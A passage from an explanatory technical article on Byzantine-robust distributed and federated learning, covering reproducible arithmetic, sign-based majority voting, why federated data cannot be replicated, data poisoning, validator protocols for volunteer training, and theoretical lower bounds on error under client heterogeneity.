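A tolerance of one millionth would fix this example, and attackers could gain very little by exploiting it. The differences wouldn't build up either, because the server sends every worker the same model at the start of each round. But the server would have to choose a tolerance that suits every layer of the network and every type of processor, and it would lose the guarantee of exact recovery.

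Arun and colleagues take the other approach and make the arithmetic identical. Their software library, RepOps, fixes the order of additions wherever that order could affect the result. In matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the computation in a neural network, each entry of the answer is a sum of products. RepOps calculates different entries in parallel but adds the products within each entry in a set order.

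This slows training because it leaves some of the processor's parallel capacity unused. In the developers' own tests, training a Llama language model with about a billion parameters took 67 per cent longer than with standard software on an A100, a large data-centre GPU, and 374 per cent longer on the smaller T4. RepOps also supported only 32-bit arithmetic and one GPU per machine, whereas large models are commonly trained at lower precision on many GPUs. Arun and colleagues compare it with an earlier method by Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in which machines calculate at higher precision and record how they round certain results so that others can round them the same way. That method slowed training by only 20 to 40 per cent, but it produced 18 megabytes of rounding records per step for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

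If arithmetic is reproducible, a system can identify the correct result even without an honest majority. In Verde, a customer gives the same training job to several companies and needs only one of them to be honest. If their answers differ, a referee finds the first operation on which they disagree and checks it. DRACO's minimum of 2f + 1 copies still applies to a server that only combines the workers' messages and recomputes nothing. But Verde requires the companies to train on the same data and the referee to have access to it. If clients have different data, reproducible arithmetic only ensures that a client repeating its own computation would get the same gradient.

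### Voting on signs

Honest participants are also more likely to agree when there are fewer possible answers. In *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient And Fault Tolerant* (Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues, 2018), each worker sends only the sign of each coordinate of its gradient. The server takes a majority vote on each coordinate, and every parameter then moves by the same fixed amount in the winning direction. Sending one bit instead of a 32-bit number also cuts communication by a factor of 32.

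In the example, the honest clients with separate data send three plus signs and the attackers send two minus signs, so plus wins even though no two honest gradients are equal. But the vote gives only the direction of the gradient, not its size, and an honest client can vote the wrong way. If the first client's batch had produced −0.2 instead of 0.8, minus would have won three to two, although the honest average would still have been 0.7.

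Bernstein and colleagues assume that every worker's gradient is an unbiased estimate of the same gradient, with errors distributed symmetrically around a single peak. An honest worker is then at least as likely to send the right sign as the wrong one. This can fail without symmetry. In their counterexample, a gradient that is 50 with probability 0.1 and −1 otherwise has an average of 4.1, but its sign is wrong 90% of the time. They measured the gradients of three randomly chosen parameters in ResNet-18 and found distributions close to what they had assumed.

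They proved that training converges if fewer than half of the workers are adversarial, but only for "blind" adversaries, who must decide how to distort their gradients before seeing them. *SignSGD* (2022) extends the analysis to Byzantine workers who know the true gradient and collude. *On the Byzantine Fault Tolerance of signSGD with Majority Vote* (Mengoli, Moll and colleagues, 2025) gives a more explicit proof.

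Let p be the probability that an honest worker sends the correct sign for a coordinate. The worst the f Byzantine workers can do is all send the wrong one. On average, the server then receives (n − f)p correct votes, and this is more than n/2 only if

f/n < 1 − 1/(2p)

If honest workers are always right, the vote can withstand any Byzantine minority. If they are right 75 per cent of the time, the limit falls to a third of all workers, and if they are right 60 per cent of the time, it falls to a sixth. Larger batches reduce noise, so honest workers are right more often. Mengoli and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits with 27 workers. With 64 examples per batch, training failed when more than a third of the workers were Byzantine, but with 512 examples it succeeded even when 48 per cent were. They ran each test only once.

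The limit also falls as training progresses, because gradients shrink while much of the noise remains. Mengoli and colleagues prove that when a gradient is as large as the standard deviation of its noise, p is at least 0.72, which is enough to withstand 30 per cent Byzantine workers. When the gradient is a tenth of that size, the guaranteed p is about 0.525 and the limit is below 5 per cent.

Identical data makes even a sign vote more reliable. In their 45-worker experiment, Rajput and colleagues also tested signSGD on CIFAR-10, with the five Byzantine workers sending −1 in every coordinate. Plain signSGD reached 35 per cent accuracy. Using DETOX to vote within groups of three before applying signSGD raised this to 79 per cent.

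### Sign votes when clients' data differ

If clients' data differ systematically, the clients are no longer all estimating the sign of one shared gradient. Take the loss ½(w − x)² from the first section and suppose that three clients hold the example 3 and two hold 13. The average example is 7, so a model at w = 5 should move up. The clients' gradients are 2, 2, 2, −8 and −8, and a descent step using their average of −2 would move the model up. But a majority vote on the signs moves it down, three to two, and it ends up near 3 even though every client is honest and there is no sampling noise.

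*Stochastic Sign Descent Methods* (2019) gives a general version of this argument. Multiplying one client's loss by a positive number can change which model is best overall, but it doesn't change the sign of any gradient. The server therefore receives the same votes and trains the same model either way, so convergence can't be guaranteed in general.

Jin, Huang and colleagues (2020) observed this failure in practice in *Stochastic-Sign SGD for Federated Learning with Theoretical Guarantees*. With 31 honest workers, each holding images from only one of ten categories, signSGD essentially failed. They made the signs random to restore some information about gradient size. A worker with gradient g sends plus with probability (c + g)/(2c) and minus otherwise, where c is at least as large as the largest absolute gradient. In the example above, with c = 8, the clients at 3 send plus with probability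 0.625 and those at 13 always send minus. The vote then goes the right way about 76 per cent of the time.

Jin and colleagues also tested both methods on handwritten digits when each worker held two or four of the ten digits. For the random signs, they used the best value of c for each coordinate.

| Attackers | Plain signs, two digits | Random signs, two digits | Plain signs, four digits | Random signs, four digits |
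|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 92.3% | 90.5% | 93.1% |
| 2 | 60.2% | 92.7% | 87.3% | 93.4% |
| 4 | 47.4% | 84.5% | 81.5% | 92.3% |

Choosing the best c requires knowing the largest gradient among the workers, which Jin and colleagues acknowledge is unknown in practice. *Magnitude Matters* (2023) also reintroduces the size of the gradient, and its analysis suggests that differences between clients do less harm when there are many clients. Differences in clients' computing power can also cause problems. In *SignSGD with Federated Voting*, Park, Poor and Lee (2024) found that the ordinary sign vote fails to converge when workers use different batch sizes, and proposed giving their votes different, learned weights.

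Even with random signs, the defence depends on how similar the clients are. For each coordinate, the guarantee that Jin and colleagues prove can cover k attackers only if k is no more than the absolute value of the honest gradients' sum divided by the largest absolute value among those gradients. Three honest clients with gradients of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 give a ratio of 2.4, so the guarantee can cover at most two attackers. Five honest clients with gradients of 2, 2, 2, −8 and −8 give a ratio of 1.25, so it can cover at most one.

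## Why a federated server cannot give clients the same batch

Tolerances and sign votes are meant to handle honest gradients that differ. A more direct fix would be to make the honest gradients identical again by having several clients compute on the same examples. In a data centre, the server does this by sending out copies of a batch, but a federated server has no batch to copy because the clients hold the training data.

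Rajput and colleagues assume that the server owns the data and can access all of it. In their conclusion, they name this assumption as the obstacle to a federated version of DETOX and say they would like to devise a version that preserves privacy. In the survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues make the same objection to redundancy-based defences in general. They add that repetition can increase communication, which federated learning aims to reduce.

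Chen and colleagues nevertheless gave federated learning as one motive for DRACO in a short abstract from February 2018, since some commercial models were already learning from people's use of their phones. For lack of space, they left out how DRACO would choose each machine's examples, which is the step that fails with phones.

Redundancy schemes also require extra computation, which is a separate objection. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (Li, Ngai and Voigt, 2023) sets them aside because the work per client grows with the number of attackers. That rules out DRACO when there are many attackers, but not when there are few. Nine hospitals that expect at most one of them to be compromised would need only three copies of each gradient, and they probably have enough computing power for that, but they would still have to see one another's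 patient records.

### Copying the data

Kairouz and colleagues define federated learning partly by the rule that raw data stay with the client. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) still describes the field's fundamental premise as protecting privacy by keeping raw data on the device.

A server can give two clients the same batch only by choosing the examples and putting them on both machines, and a federated server can do neither. It can tell every client to use its 100 most recent photographs, but those photographs are different on every phone.

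The server could instead ask clients to send examples directly to one another, encrypted so that the server could not read them. But the clients that received the examples could read them, and some of those clients may be Byzantine. Suppose five of 45 clients are attackers, as in the DRACO and DETOX experiments. Exact recovery then takes 11 copies of each gradient, so every honest client has to send its examples to ten others. If the server picks those ten at random, there is a 74 per cent chance that at least one is an attacker. With DETOX's groups of three, the chance is 22 per cent. A defence against five attackers would therefore show them the private data of many honest clients. Some schemes limit this exposure by sharing data in encoded form, which has drawbacks that a later section discusses.

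Copying may also be illegal. Kairouz and colleagues give the examples of HIPAA and FERPA, United States laws that restrict the sharing of patients' and students' records respectively. Federated learning appeals to hospitals and schools partly because it lets them train a model together without combining such records.

### Clients that come and go

DETOX's fixed groups cannot work with phones, most of which take part in a training task once or never. Cross-device systems typically don't use client identifiers, so the server can't address a particular phone. The server would have to draw new groups every round from whichever devices were available.

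Some of those devices would then drop out. If each has a 5 per cent chance of doing so, the chance of losing at least one member is 14 per cent for a group of three and 43 per cent for a group of 11. The honest members of a DRACO group may outnumber the attackers by only one, in which case losing one honest member ties the vote.

Random selection also makes the number of attackers vary from round to round. Li and colleagues had every client take part in every round of their experiments because a random sample might contain more malicious clients than honest ones. Even when attackers are rare, a fixed f will sometimes be too low. Suppose that 1 per cent of devices are malicious and the server selects 50 per round and sets f to 2. The sample will include more than two attackers in about 1.4 per cent of rounds. Kairouz and colleagues report that a cross-device training run typically lasts 500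 to 10,000 rounds, so exact recovery would lose its guarantee in about seven rounds of the shortest runs and about 140 of the longest.

The server can work around these problems by selecting spare clients and raising f, but this requires more repeated computation. The problems hardly arise in cross-silo training, where the server knows its clients and nearly all of them take part in every round.

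### Updates that the server cannot see

A model update can reveal something about the examples used to compute it, even if the data never leaves the device. Many federated systems therefore add secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of the updates. In one common design, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. Each update then looks random to the server, but the random numbers cancel in the sum.

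This leaves the server with no individual reports to vote on. If three clients hold copies of the same batch and report 1, 1 and −10, the server receives only their sum, −8. Reports of −2, −3 and −3 would have given the same total. *CQSA* (2026) notes that secure aggregation can limit the server's ability to detect Byzantine behaviour in this way. *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) describes the general conflict between hiding each client's contribution for privacy and comparing contributions for security.

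Researchers have found partial ways around this. Kairouz and colleagues cite a method that approximates the geometric median by running secure aggregation a few times, though they say it is unclear which other robust rules could work under secure aggregation. *FORTA* (2025) describes newer schemes in which the server measures the distances between updates without seeing the updates.

A majority vote might be easier to combine with secure aggregation than most robust rules, because the server needs to know only which reports are identical. Each client could send a hash of its update, a short string that changes unpredictably if any part of the update changes. The client would also have to prove that the hash matched the update hidden in the sum, or an attacker could copy an honest client's hash and submit a false update. Secure aggregation therefore seriously complicates voting but probably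 does not rule it out. A federated system can also run without secure aggregation, with weaker privacy.

### One attacker with many clients

Unlike a data centre operator, who knows how many machines there are, the operator of a federated system that anyone can join does not know how many people control its clients. One attacker may register many clients, which is called a Sybil attack. Kairouz and colleagues warn that such attacks may be much harder to detect in federated learning because the server has no access to the clients' data.

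Suppose an attacker registers 1,500 false clients alongside 1,000 genuine ones. In random groups of three, the attacker has a majority in about 65 per cent of groups. With groups of 11, the figure rises to 75 per cent, because a larger random group is more likely to have the same majority as the whole population. DETOX's groups filter out attackers only while attackers are a minority overall.

The same attack defeats the median and other robust rules that assume an honest majority, so the weakness is not specific to voting. It is a reason to control who may join a federated system.

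### False data and false computation

Even if a system overcame all of these obstacles and gave several clients perfect copies of one client's examples, the vote would show only that they had computed the gradient correctly, not that the examples were genuine.

DRACO (Chen et al., 2018) defines an adversarial machine as one that does not return the prescribed gradient for its allocated samples. By that definition, a client that falsifies its examples and then computes their gradient correctly is not an adversary.

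In the toy model with loss ½(w − x)², let w be 5 and let a client hold the example 3, whose gradient is 2. The client replaces the example with 51 and sends copies of 51 to two honest clients. All three now compute and report 5 − 51 = −46, so the vote is unanimous and the server accepts −46. In the first section, a single Byzantine worker used the same false report to drive the model away from the data.

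Li and colleagues include a practical attack of this kind, called label flipping. If there are L classes numbered from 0, the attacker changes each label l to L − 1 − l. With handwritten digits, every 0 becomes a 9 and every 1 becomes an 8. The attacker needs access only to the examples, not to the training software. An attacker who poisons data can also have a narrower aim. Kairouz and colleagues describe one who adds a small visual mark to pictures of green cars and labels them as birds. The model learns to associate the mark with birds but stays accurate on other pictures.

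Clients can supply false data without malice. For example, a faulty program might invert the pixels of a phone's photographs. Every machine that received copies of them would compute the same gradient, so a majority vote would accept it.

Data centres can have poisoned data too, but their operators can inspect it. Kairouz and colleagues point out that methods for finding and removing poisoned examples generally require access to the clients' data or similar data, so they don't work directly in federated learning.

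Copying would still limit the attacker. A Byzantine client that reports alone can send any vector it likes, but one whose work others repeat can influence the model only through its examples. A vote would therefore block direct manipulation of updates, which Kairouz and colleagues conjecture is the stronger attack, although they knew of no formal proof. It would not block data poisoning, which they suggest many more clients may be able to carry out, especially in cross-device systems.

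### Hospitals that pool records and clients whose data overlap

If the nine hospitals obtain permission to pool their records for training, the server can assign any record to any hospital. It can then form three groups of three and use DRACO's repetition code, which recovers the exact sum even if one hospital is compromised. This works even though the hospitals are in different cities and different organisations run them.

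At least three hospitals can now read each record, so the project has become ordinary distributed training over long distances. If the hospitals pool only some of their records, the vote protects only the gradients from those records. A compromised hospital can still send any vector as the gradient of its unshared records, and if the server adds that vector to the exact result from the shared records, the total can be as wrong as a plain average.

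Clients may also hold some of the same examples by chance. Two friends may have the same photograph on their phones, or two hospitals may have treated the same patient. Such overlap rarely produces identical gradients, because each client averages over its whole batch. Suppose w is 5, one client holds the examples 4, 3, 2 and 3, and another holds 4, 3, 2 and 7. Three of their four examples match, but their average gradients are 2 and 1.

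Accidental overlap between clients' data gives a server little help in detecting attackers. Clients could report the gradients of their shared examples separately, but they would first have to find out which examples they shared without revealing the others. At least three clients would have to hold an example before honest ones could outvote an attacker, and an attacker could avoid the check by denying that it held the example.

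### Volunteers who train on public data

Volunteer computing is a harder test of the claim that what matters is who holds the data. Like phones in federated learning, the machines belong to strangers, may be anywhere in the world and can leave at any time, but the training data is public.

Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, designed a protocol for this setting. It has no central server and assumes that fewer than half of the participants, called peers, are Byzantine. The peers carry out these steps:

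1. A public random seed determines each peer's batch, so every peer knows which examples the others should be using.
2. Each peer computes its gradient and broadcasts hashes of it. It cannot change the gradient afterwards without the others noticing.
3. The peers combine their gradients, with each peer responsible for one part of the vector. They use CenteredClip, a robust rule that limits how far any one gradient can pull the result.
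4. The peers jointly generate a random number that none of them can predict or control. It selects a few peers as validators and gives each of them another peer to check.
5. Each validator recomputes the other peer's gradient instead of computing a new one of its own, and makes an accusation if the results differ.
6. After an accusation, all the other peers repeat the calculation and compare it with the hashes. They ban the accused peer if it cheated, and the validator if the accusation was false.

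A further test checks that the peers combined the gradients correctly. The checks add some traffic, but the amount does not depend on the size of the model.

This method repeats some work but doesn't routinely take a vote. Most gradients are computed once, and the whole group repeats a calculation only after an accusation. With seven attackers among 16 peers, DRACO would need 15 peers to compute each gradient. Gorbunov and colleagues used one or two validators per step, and two validators take up an eighth of the computing power. In exchange, they gave up exact recovery, so attackers can distort the model until a validator catches them, and only CenteredClip limits the damage in the meantime.

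Gorbunov and colleagues tested the protocol by training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with seven Byzantine peers out of 16. The attackers behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then attacked at every step. With one validator, a given attacker has about a 4 per cent chance per step of being checked by an honest peer. The peers usually banned all seven attackers within 150 steps. With the stronger of two clipping settings, one validator was enough against every attack except "a little is enough", which required two. Accuracy then recovered quickly. They ran each experiment five times, which makes these results more reliable than many in this literature.

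They also trained ALBERT-large, a language model, on 16 machines, seven of them malicious. The model recovered from the attacks much faster than it could have been retrained to the same point. They left out the "a little is enough" attack because it was hard to run efficiently across real machines.

Public data also helps against Sybil attacks. Gorbunov and colleagues propose an additional rule that requires a newcomer to compute gradients honestly for many consecutive steps before it may contribute to the model. An attacker who wants many identities therefore needs the computing power to support them. Their paper presents this rule as a heuristic, without a full guarantee.

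To check a peer's gradient, another peer needs access to the same dataset and must know which examples that peer used. The public seeds identify those examples. *Distributed Deep Learning in Open Collaborations* (2021) describes a volunteer system in which each peer downloads pieces of a shared dataset in its own random order, so access to the dataset alone would not show which examples a peer had used.

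Later systems for untrusted machines also assume the organiser can access the data. One example is Verde, the refereed system from the previous section, which at least doubles the total work. Arun and colleagues estimate that a cryptographic proof of the same computation would multiply the work by at least 10,000.

*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) avoids duplicating any work. Each machine runs only some of the network's layers and passes its results to the next. Trusted machines between the stages keep a running average of these results and flag workers whose output strays too far from it. Dolatabadi and colleagues accept that duplicating all the work would guarantee detection, and cite DETOX as an example, but reject it because it slows training.

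The method trained a model with about four billion parameters on 176 workers, and the final loss was 3.71 under attack, compared with 3.67 without one. It missed some weaker attacks. When attackers reversed the signs of gradients in a smaller model, it caught none of the attackers, and the loss rose from 3.82 to between 3.89 and 3.99. It also relies on honest workers to run the first and last layers, which handle the training data.

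Designers can therefore have scattered, unreliable and even hostile machines repeat each other's work if the extra computation is worthwhile, but not when each machine alone holds its data. In the protocol of Gorbunov and colleagues, the other peers settle an accusation by recomputing the disputed gradient. If the examples were private, only the accused machine could recompute it.

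## What no defence can guarantee when each dataset has one holder

If only one client can compute a gradient and it sends a false value, no decoder can recover the true gradient, because no other client's message depends on it. DRACO's bound implies the same limit. It requires at least 2f + 1 copies of each gradient to tolerate f Byzantine machines, and client-held data allows only one copy, so f must be 0.

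That bound applies to recovering the exact sum of gradients in every round. A federated server could pursue the weaker goal of a good final model. Nobody can know what a Byzantine client's data really contain, so the usual target is the model that minimises the average loss of the honest clients. Whether the server can reach it depends on how the honest clients' data are related.

### Three clients, one of whom may be lying

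Suppose three clients train a model with a single parameter w, and at most one of them is Byzantine. Let each client send its whole loss function, which gives the server more information than one gradient would. The server receives w², (w − 1)² and (w − 5)², which are lowest at 0, 1 and 5.

For losses of this form, the best model for a group is the average of its members' best values. If the client at 5 is lying, the honest clients are at 0 and 1, and the target is 0.5. If the client at 0 is lying, the honest clients are at 1 and 5, and the target is 3. The server receives the same three functions in both cases, so it must give the same answer. The two targets are 2.5 apart, so any answer is wrong by at least 1.25 in one of the cases. The answer 1.75 is wrong by exactly 1.25 in both. The median, 1, is wrong by only 0.5 in the first case but by 2 in the second.

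More rounds of training do not help, because a liar can answer every request just as an honest client with that loss would.

The client at 5 could be an attacker or a hospital with unusual patients. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2022) make this point about any odd-looking update in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*. The server should ignore the update if it is an attack and value it if it comes from specialised data, but the server cannot tell which it is. The paper also introduces an attack called mimic, in which the Byzantine workers all copy one honest worker's reports. The copies do not look odd, but they give that worker's data too much influence.

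One experiment tested the mimic attack on handwritten digit recognition, with five Byzantine workers out of 25. The coordinate-wise median reached 91 per cent accuracy when the workers' data came from the same distribution, but only 64 per cent when each worker held different digits.

The error in the three-client example also has no upper limit. If the last client reports (w − K)² instead of (w − 5)², the two possible targets are 0.5 and (1 + K)/2, and the unavoidable error is K/4. When K is 1,000, the error is 250. The server can rule out such an error only if it has reason to believe that honest clients cannot differ that much, so any guarantee needs an assumption about the honest clients' data.

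### When the final model can still be exact

Gupta and Vaidya (2020), in *Resilience in Collaborative Optimization*, identified the assumption that makes an exact answer possible. They call it 2f-redundancy. Let Mᵢ be the set of models that minimise client i's loss. For any two groups S₁ and S₂ of n − 2f clients each, the condition is

⋂ Mᵢ (over i in S₁) = ⋂ Mᵢ (over i in S₂) ≠ ∅

Every group of n − 2f clients must have at least one model that is best for all its members at once, and every group must have the same set of such models.

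The theorem assumes that f is less than n/2, that every client's loss is convex and differentiable, and that the total loss of any group of clients has a finite minimiser. Under these assumptions, an algorithm can always find a model that minimises the honest clients' total loss, despite up to f Byzantine clients, if and only if the clients satisfy 2f-redundancy. The "if" part holds even without convexity or differentiability. The result covers only the final model, whereas DRACO guarantees the exact gradient in each round.

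In the three-client example, n − 2f is 1, so each client on its own must have the same best model. Their best models are 0, 1 and 5, so the condition fails, even for just the clients at 0 and 1.

To prove that redundancy is necessary, suppose that every client is honest. The server cannot rule out that client i is a Byzantine client behaving honestly for now, so the model it returns must minimise the total loss both with and without client i. Both totals have zero gradient at that model, so client i's own gradient is also zero there, and the model minimises client i's loss. The same argument applies to every client, so a single model must minimise every client's loss.

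Suppose another model, w′, would suit n − 2f of the honest clients equally well, but not the other f. The f Byzantine clients can pretend that only w′ suits them. Then n − f clients favour w′, and the server cannot distinguish this from a case in which those n − f are honest and the f objectors are lying. The 2f therefore consists of the f liars and the f honest clients whom the server could mistake for liars, much as in DRACO's bound.

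Gupta and Vaidya compare their condition with error-correcting codes, some of which can recover a message from any n − 2f correct symbols out of n. DRACO's server creates this kind of redundancy by copying data, but in federated learning the clients' data must already contain it.

To prove that redundancy is sufficient, Gupta and Vaidya describe an algorithm that collects every client's full loss function. It searches for a model and a set of n − f clients such that the model minimises the total loss of every subgroup of n − 2f clients in the set. At least one of those subgroups is entirely honest, so redundancy ensures that the model also minimises the total loss of all honest clients. The search is impractical at any real scale. With 45 clients, five of them Byzantine, there are about 1.2 million sets, each with about 658,000 subgroups. A full loss function can also reveal private data.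 For example, a loss of (w − 5)² reveals the value 5. More practical algorithms exist, but they need further assumptions about the losses.

### Models large enough to fit every client

2f-redundancy can hold without copied data. According to *Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Federated Local SGD under 2f-Redundancy* (2021), it holds trivially when all clients draw their data from the same distribution. It can also hold when the distributions differ, if the data of any n − 2f honest clients are enough to solve the whole problem.

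The claim about a shared distribution holds for losses averaged over the entire distribution, but real clients have finite samples. Their best models differ slightly for the same reason their gradients do, so the redundancy is only approximate. *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (2021) describes a version of redundancy with a tolerance ε. This version is necessary and sufficient for getting close to the best model, and ε determines how close.

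A neural network with enough parameters can often fit every client's training data at once, so the clients share a best model even though their data differ. Karimireddy and colleagues argue that this is typical of realistic deep learning. The condition also requires any n − 2f clients to have enough data to rule out the models that would not suit the others, and this gets harder as the model gets larger.

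A model with two parameters, a and b, shows the problem. Honest clients 1 and 2 have the losses (a − 1)² and (b − 2)², so a = 1 and b = 2 fits both perfectly. Client 3 is Byzantine and reports (a + b − 10)². Each pair of clients now has its own perfect solution:

| Clients | Model that fits both perfectly |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | a = 1, b = 2 |
| 1 and 3 | a = 1, b = 9 |
| 2 and 3 | a = 8, b = 2 |

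The server can detect that a client is lying, but not which one. It could identify the liar if there were a fourth client, also honest, with the loss (a − b + 1)². Any two of the three honest clients would then determine that a = 1 and b = 2. The liar could not make three clients agree on any other solution, because at least two of them would be honest.

The difficulty in federated learning is data that few clients have. Suppose only one hospital treats a rare disease. A large neural network could fit that hospital's records along with everyone else's, but the other hospitals' records do not determine how to diagnose the disease. A Byzantine client could invent cases with the opposite diagnosis, and the server could not tell which client to believe. 2f-redundancy requires that the necessary information remain after any f honest clients are removed, so at least f + 1 honest clients must have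 it. DRACO's vote also needs f + 1 honest copies.

*Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) describes an easier case. If each client's loss has only one point where its gradient is zero, and that point is the same for all honest clients, Byzantine clients cannot deviate without standing out. The losses of large networks generally have many such points, so this result does not apply to them.

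Even without redundancy, Gupta and Vaidya give a weaker guarantee for non-negative losses. For each group of n − f clients, the server finds the model that minimises the group's total loss, then uses the model from the group with the lowest total. Under that model, the total loss of all but at most f honest clients is no higher than the lowest total that all the honest clients could have achieved together.

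In the three-client example, the lowest total losses are 0.5 for the clients at 0 and 1, 8 for those at 1 and 5, and 12.5 for those at 0 and 5. The server therefore chooses w = 0.5. If the client at 0 was lying, the guarantee still holds, but only because it leaves out the honest client at 5, whose loss is 20.25, so it does not protect an honest client with unusual data.

### Measuring how much honest clients differ

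If no single model is best for every honest client, a guarantee can only be approximate, and its accuracy depends on how different the clients are. The usual measure of heterogeneity is the mean squared distance between the honest clients' gradients and their average. Let gᵢ(w) be the gradient of client i's loss over all its data, and ḡ(w) the average for the n − f honest clients. The simplest assumption is that, for every model w,

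(1/(n − f)) · Σ ‖gᵢ(w) − ḡ(w)‖² ≤ G²

where the sum covers the honest clients. For the clients at 1 and 5, the gradients are 2(w − 1) and 2(w − 5). Each is 4 away from the average, so G is 4. For the clients at 0 and 1, G is 1.

This measure excludes sampling noise. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that larger batches bring gradients closer together when clients' data come from the same distribution, but not when each client has different classes.

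Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, showed that a fixed G is often unrealistic, even for least-squares regression, one of the simplest ways to fit a model to data. In their example, one client's loss is ½w² and the other's is constant. The gradients are w and 0, so their mean squared distance from the average is w²/4, which grows without limit as w moves away from zero. They therefore use a broader assumption:

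(1/(n − f)) · Σ ‖gᵢ(w) − ḡ(w)‖² ≤ G² + B² · ‖ḡ(w)‖²

The new term lets the clients' gradients differ more when the average gradient is large, as it often is early in training. In the regression example, the average gradient is w/2, so G = 0 and B = 1 are enough. The average gradient is zero at the honest clients' best model, so only G limits how much their gradients can differ there. B depends largely on differences in curvature, which is how steeply each client's loss rises around its minimum.

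For smooth convex losses, Allouah and colleagues prove that B² never needs to exceed 2L_max/μ − 1, where L_max is the greatest curvature of any client's loss and μ is roughly the smallest curvature of the average loss. This bound can be much larger than necessary, as in the regression example, where it gives B² = 3 but 1 is enough.

### The unavoidable error and the breakdown point

For the simpler measure, with B = 0, Karimireddy and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee an error below a constant times (f/n) · G²/μ. The error is how far the honest clients' average loss is above its minimum. The bound holds however many gradients the clients compute and however long training lasts.

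Allouah and colleagues extended this to B above zero. Their theorem makes three assumptions:

1. At least one client is Byzantine, but fewer than half are.
2. The honest clients' average loss is smooth and strongly convex. In other words, it is bowl-shaped, with a curvature between two positive numbers, μ and L, where μ is less than L.
3. The honest clients satisfy the broader heterogeneity assumption, with G above zero.

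Under these conditions, no algorithm can guarantee any finite error unless f/n is less than 1/(2 + B²). This limit is the breakdown point. Below it, the smallest error that an algorithm can guarantee is still at least

(G²/8μ) · f / (n − (2 + B²)f)

The table shows the breakdown point for several values of B², along with the second factor in this formula when 10 or 20 per cent of clients are Byzantine.

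| B² | Breakdown point | Factor at 10% Byzantine | Factor at 20% Byzantine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 33.3% | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.20 | No guarantee |
| 8 | 10% | No guarantee | No guarantee |

Assuming a bowl-shaped loss does not weaken the result, because a defence that works for a wider class of losses must also work for these simple ones. For losses with many minima, where even an honest system may not find the best model, the researchers give a similar lower bound on the squared gradient at the final model.

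The three-client example agrees with the formula. With μ = 2, B = 0 and G = 4, which covers the honest clients in both cases, the formula gives a minimum error of 1. In the example, any answer is at least 1.25 from one of the targets, which raises the average honest loss by at least 1.25², or about 1.56.

The proof again relies on two cases that the server cannot tell apart, but now the losses differ in curvature. In a small version with three clients, the losses are (w − z)², (w/z)² and w², and either the first or the third client is lying. When z is large, (w/z)² is almost flat, so the second client barely affects which model is best. The target is then close to z if the third client is lying, and 0 if the first client is lying.

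In both cases, the honest clients satisfy the heterogeneity assumption with G = 1 and B = 1 for any value of z. With z = 10, the targets are 9.9 and 0, so any answer is wrong by at least 4.95 in at least one of the two cases. With z = 1,000, the unavoidable error is about 500. The assumption therefore doesn't limit the error when one third of the clients are Byzantine, which is the breakdown point for B = 1.

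The same arrangement explains the general formula. Suppose n − 2f honest clients have gradients of almost zero at some model, and the other f honest clients all have the gradient v. The average is then fv/(n − f), and the mean squared distance from it is (n − 2f)/f times the square of the average. The heterogeneity assumption permits this pattern if B² is at least (n − 2f)/f, or equivalently if f/n is at least 1/(2 + B²). The f Byzantine clients can then oppose the f honest clients with gradient v, and the large group with near-zero gradients has almost no influence on the result.

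Allouah and colleagues looked for a breakdown point by training a simple classifier on handwritten digits. They used ten honest workers, each with digits of a single class, and between one and nine Byzantine workers that reversed their gradients. All four robust rules they tested failed once the Byzantine share exceeded a quarter, which took four attackers. This fits a breakdown point below one half. It does not confirm the formula, because they did not predict the one-quarter threshold from a separate measurement of B, and an untested rule might have tolerated more attackers.

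Their lower bound on the error is close to the best possible. They prove that gradient descent with a suitable robust rule, of the kind described in the next section, can achieve an error of the same order, though its breakdown point is somewhat lower.

If a large model fits every honest client's data, G is 0 and the formula no longer implies any unavoidable error. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can then reach an exact optimum, but their proof requires B² to be less than 1/(60c · f/n), where c is a constant that depends on the robust rule. If c were 1 and 10 per cent of clients were Byzantine, B² would have to be below about 0.17. The breakdown point at 10 per cent is B² = 8, so the theorem covers only a small part of the range that the impossibility result does not rule out.

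### What more computation and more data can change

*Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) separates the error that further training can remove from the error it cannot. The error that remains comes from Byzantine clients exploiting data heterogeneity, and it is proportional to G. The removable error shrinks as clients compute more gradients, but more slowly when some clients are Byzantine. Part of the extra computation this requires depends on the share of clients that are Byzantine and on the sampling noise, and adding clients does not reduce that part if the share stays the same.

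Shi and colleagues also designed methods that match their lower bounds up to logarithmic factors for non-convex losses. For strongly convex losses, their published upper and lower bounds still differ by factors that depend on the ratio of the greatest to the smallest curvature. Their analysis sets B = 0, so it does not cover the regression problems that led Allouah and colleagues to add B.

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) uses a different construction to show how a robust aggregation rule can cause a permanent error. Two honest clients have losses that differ in both curvature and slope but average to μw²/2, which is lowest at w = 0. A rule can meet the formal definition of robustness and still return the gradients of a different function, so training moves towards the wrong minimum.

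Some recent work tries to make the heterogeneity assumption easier to satisfy. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) bounds B by comparing the clients' Hessians, the second-derivative matrices that describe curvature. Clients with very different best models can then have a small B if their losses curve in similar ways. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) bounds the differences between gradients only at the initial model. Such a bound always exists, so the assumption always holds, but a larger bound weakens the resulting guarantee. Neither approach can remove the lower bounds, which apply to every algorithm.

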